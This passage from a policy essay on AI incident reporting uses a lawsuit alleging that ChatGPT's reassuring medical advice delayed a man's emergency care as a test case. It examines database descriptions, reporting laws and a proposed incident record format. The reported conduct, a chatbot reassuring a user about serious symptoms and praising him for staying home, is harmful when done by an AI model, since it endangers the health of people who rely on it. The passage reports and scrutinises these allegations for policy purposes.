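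Winters's lawyers dated the complaint 21 July 2026, a year after the emergency. Nine days later, the AI Incident Database had an entry for the case, *Incident 1609* (2026). The entry has three reports attached: an article in The New York Times, one from Reuters, and a press release by Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing Winters. All three draw on the lawsuit, and no other reports had been added by late November.

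Daniel Atherton, the editor, worded the description carefully. In it, ChatGPT "allegedly" gave the advice, Winters was "reportedly" hospitalised, and the suit "alleges" that delay and inactivity contributed. Atherton also explained the choice of date and linked to the complaint. The OECD's monitor described a similar case far more bluntly. OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) concerns Warren Tierney, an Irishman who asked ChatGPT about a sore throat and later learned that he had late-stage cancer. In the title alone, the monitor asserts that the advice was misleading and that it delayed the diagnosis.

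"Allegedly" and its synonyms can't show which parts of the Winters case are well supported. His clots are probably easy to prove from scans, and OpenAI could confirm the messages from its servers. But nobody can look up whether he would have gone to hospital without ChatGPT.

The complaint includes details that would help a reader judge his claims, but they don't fit in a description of about 500 characters. Some support Winters. His lawyers quote hospital notes recording that he had relied on ChatGPT and that its information was unreliable or incomplete. Staff wrote those notes long before he sued, so his account of using ChatGPT for medical advice doesn't depend on what he remembered a year later.

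His lawyers write that his doctors blamed the clots on immobility, and ChatGPT had encouraged him to stay in the recliner. But they also write that he was there because he felt faint whenever he moved. The doctors thought it possible that his symptoms at home came from a series of smaller clots. If those began before he took to the recliner, ChatGPT's advice to rest can't have started the illness. The claim that ChatGPT delayed his treatment would then look stronger, because a doctor who saw him in June might have found the clots, though the ambulance crew had examined him without raising concerns.

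ChatGPT's conduct also varied. In October 2024 it told Winters to consult a healthcare provider about numbness in his thigh, and in June 2025 it mentioned seeing a neurologist. His lawyers allege that such advice became rarer as he used ChatGPT more and include a graph of the trend, but a reader would need the whole log to check it.

Parts of the complaint seem hastily drafted. The lawyers refer to a "fatal injury" in California, though Winters survived and lives in Florida. They also say an exchange about avoiding rehabilitation took place "only days after" the embolism, but they date it 14 July, the next day. These slips are a reason to check the dates against an account export, though they don't discredit the quoted messages.

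Winters's route into the database is common. The first four entries on the AI Incident Database's page about chatbot developers all come from lawsuits against OpenAI. People who were harmed but never found a lawyer or a reporter are much less likely to appear there. Users can add a "variant", a similar case involving the same system, without any outside report. But a variant is listed under the first reported incident and has to resemble a case already in the database, so someone with a new kind of harm can't use this option.

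### Standard forms and ways of reading them

The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 to make official reports easier to compare. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the harm and the AI system involved. The framework has to work for hiring software and self-driving cars as well as chatbots, so a country that adopted it would still need to add questions about chat logs.

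The framework by Mengesha and colleagues, which underlies the estimates of suicide-related conversations discussed earlier, starts after someone has collected the reports. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count, and over what period. For cases like Winters's, the question might be "Among US adults who ask a chatbot about new symptoms, how many delay urgent care because it reassured them, per year?"

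The analyst then looks for figures on exposure and harm. Direct measurements are best, followed by estimates pieced together from partial sources, then expert judgment. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to answer. For the Winters question, exposure is easier to estimate than harm. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information, twice as many as in 2024. They cite no comparable figure for delayed care, so the analyst might well decline to answer.

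Mengesha and colleagues also describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it with AI, record it and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report and decide that it is within scope. Winters's case passed all six because he survived, kept his chats and sued. If he had died in the recliner, his family might have attributed his death to a heart problem and never looked at his phone.

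The way a database collects stories also affects its incident count. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor had 9,218. The monitor uses software to group articles about the same event, but only within a rolling four-day window, so a report on a verdict in the Winters case could become a new incident. The software can also wrongly combine separate cases. OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025) treats several people's stories on Reddit and a Rolling Stone feature as one event. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, that material would be a general concern, or separate incidents if an editor could tell the people apart.

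### What companies must report by law

Few of the harms in this field trigger a legal duty to report. The main rules are:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | From when | Would a case like Winters's count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most computationally expensive ones | Critical safety incidents | January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | 2027 | No |
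| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | August 2025 | Possibly, if it happened in the EU |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Probably not |

Under SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include a model theft that leads to injury and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. If a chatbot's bad advice put thousands of users in hospital in separate incidents, that wouldn't meet the threshold. Members of the public can also submit reports, but only about the same narrow class of incidents.

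The European definition is much closer to ordinary consumer harm. A serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, such as a massive pulmonary embolism, even if the AI led to it only indirectly. But Article 73 concerns uses that the law lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and these normally don't include general-purpose chatbots. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which is why the dates in the table are so late.

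Article 55 is therefore the more promising route, because it applies to the companies behind the largest models. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) overlooks Article 55 when it states that the AI Act leaves commercially available chatbots unregulated. In practice, though, that claim may not be far wrong, because a company can't report that a user went to hospital unless it learns about it, and users have no reason to tell the company.

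Even when a company reports an incident, outsiders may learn little. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the two EU articles go to different authorities, and that nobody is required to combine or publish them. They also complain that the definition of a "serious incident" excludes many harms that most people would call serious. For example, it probably doesn't cover the loss suffered by someone who quit a job because a chatbot praised an imaginary discovery.

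### Who should report, and to whom

A government that wanted to cover ordinary harms would have to decide who reports, what counts, who sees the reports and what happens next. In June 2025 a group of experts convened by California's governor published a report on frontier AI policy. It favoured compulsory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users. SB 53, which passed later that year, includes a version of both, but sets the threshold for harm so high that users will rarely have anything to report.

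*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that organisations should have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others. The public and journalists would also have an easy way to report. Each report would contain a standard set of information and go to an independent body. CSET looked at other industries and found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could properly compare.

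Chatbot harms give a more specific reason to combine compulsory company reports with user reports, since an adequate report needs information from both. The user knows about details such as a hospital stay, lost sleep or the use of psychedelic mushrooms, while the company knows which model replied and what was in the system prompt. A compulsory scheme for companies alone would therefore miss most harms, and a form for users alone would keep producing reports about "ChatGPT" with no version.

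CSET also wants an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, as transport safety boards do for accidents. An agency with the power to demand logs could settle whether a quotation was genuine without waiting for a lawsuit. It would be expensive and could take only a few cases a year, which is another reason to keep a decent register of the rest.

Bockting and colleagues call for a public register where health professionals, consumers and relatives could report harm from chatbots, as they can for medicines. Their proposal is one sentence long and doesn't describe the reporting form. They list the right groups, though. Relatives' accounts mostly reach the AI Incident Database after a lawyer or journalist has written them up.

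Paeth and colleagues offer the most useful advice on handling a doubtful report. One of the classification schemes attached to the AI Incident Database has annotators mark each fact as "known" or "potential", copy the passage they relied on, and give their reasons. Other experts can later upgrade or downgrade the fact. This lets a database publish an uncertain case without overstating what is known, and readers can dispute one annotation without rejecting the rest.

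### A model record

A register that combined these ideas could accept a report that includes the same four basic facts drug regulators ask for. It would then add other fields, each with its own grade or "unknown". It shouldn't combine the grades into an overall score, because an average would hide that a case has a certified log but a very weak causal claim, or a well-documented poisoning but no log.

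The table shows what an editor would enter and how Incident 1609 might look.

| Field | What an editor enters | Incident 1609 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | What happened, and whether the evidence is an independently checked record, a quoted record or an account | Massive pulmonary embolism on 13 July 2025; hospital notes quoted by his lawyers |
| Log | Grade of provenance from A to E, plus how much of the log is available | D; excerpts chosen by his lawyers |
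| Chatbot conduct | The replies at issue, marked "known" or "potential", with the messages around them | Potential: reassured him about symptoms and praised him for staying home; elsewhere advised seeing a provider |
| Causation | Each causal claim separately, who makes it, and any clinician's assessment | His lawyers claim that ChatGPT delayed treatment and that its advice to stay still contributed to the clots; no independent assessment recorded |
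| Rival explanations | Other possible causes, including any that the source mentions only in passing | Dizziness kept him in the recliner; smaller clots may have come first; he already distrusted doctors |
| Model and settings | Version, dates, memory, custom instructions | GPT-4o, according to his lawyers; memory on; custom instructions unknown |
| Exposure | When use began, hours or messages per day, and any change before the harm | Use from June 2024; advice about dizziness from 4 June 2025; daily totals not recorded |
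| Duplicate links | Other reports about the same person, and the source they share | Two news articles and a press release, all based on one lawsuit |
| Provider's reply | What the company accepts, disputes or declines to answer | OpenAI disputes the broader allegations; its position on each quoted message unknown |
| Revision history | What changed, when and why | Entry created on 30 July 2026; review when the court rules or the full log appears |

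The company's reply in the table comes from MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*, which adds that OpenAI maintains ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. The present system has no obvious place for such a reply, because Atherton and McGregor define an incident response as a concrete action, such as a recall or an apology, and a denial isn't one. A separate field for company replies would also make evasions easier to see. For example, an editor could record that a company said an excerpt lacked context but never disputed the words.

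An editor could use public documents to fill in every part of the table except causation in an afternoon. A doctor who read the current record might classify causation as "conditional", the category for cases that need more data, because hospital scans could show whether some of the clots were old. The entry should name whoever made that judgment, and it should say "not assessed" until someone does.

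The AI Incident Database has a page of past versions for each entry, but it needs a rule that discredited cases stay visible. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to remove an entry if the evidence for AI involvement is discredited. That may be sensible for a fake video, but removing reports of suspected harms to health would destroy information about false alarms. Venning could check what became of the warnings from 1963 only because libraries still had the journals containing the wrong ones.

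### Distressed reporters, false reports and overworked editors

A woman who left hospital last week shouldn't have to fill in ten fields about a painful month. Under this scheme, she would give the four basic facts, and an editor could ask for the rest when she felt better. Saving the log is urgent because it may later be lost. Downloading a complete export is easier for her than choosing screenshots, since she doesn't have to reread anything.

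Leaking a complete chat export could do serious harm, and the database doesn't need to hold one. The person reporting the incident could keep the file and submit only its hash, which would let a researcher or court confirm years later that the file was the same. A serious accusation would still need a check against the provider's copy.

Databases need fewer procedures for handling names. Atherton and McGregor already tell editors to describe a harmed group first and to name a private person only when that helps, for instance because the person has chosen to sue in public. Winters meets that condition, but a woman who fills in a form at home does not, so her entry could say "chatbot user in her thirties".

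False reports are a harder problem, because anyone can submit a report when little evidence is required. A troll could invent a suicide, an employee of one AI company could report a competitor's chatbot, or a law firm could encourage clients to file reports and then cite the total in court. Requiring proof at submission would stop much of this, but it would also exclude most true reports, since few people have their logs certified.

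A reasonable compromise would be for databases to accept every submission but publish fewer of them. A private submission could stay in a queue, searchable by approved researchers, until someone independent has confirmed either the harm or the log. The bromide case would qualify for publication because a blood test confirmed the harm, although nobody has seen the conversation. An anonymous story with no confirmation of either would stay in the queue, where it could still help to reveal a cluster of similar cases. Lawsuits and news stories are already public, so editors could keep publishing them, with the grades attached.

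Most of the editors who would assign these grades aren't clinicians, and even experienced clinicians often disagree about causation. These are good reasons to leave the causation field to volunteers with medical training and to show both answers when two of them disagree. The other fields don't require medical training, because any editor can tell that three reports share one lawsuit or that an ambulance crew found the patient stable.

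The most practical objection to requiring full records is the workload. The database's numbering went from 1609 at the end of July to at least 1783 by late November, or about ten new entries a week. If each full record took two hours, the work would fill half of one person's week. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, annotators had applied the scheme with "known" and "potential" facts to only 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents.

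Many of the new fields would therefore stay empty, at least at first. Editors could begin with chatbot cases that involve a death or a hospital stay, and with the fields for where the chat log came from and what else could explain the harm. They can usually fill in these fields just by carefully reading the complaint or article they already have open.
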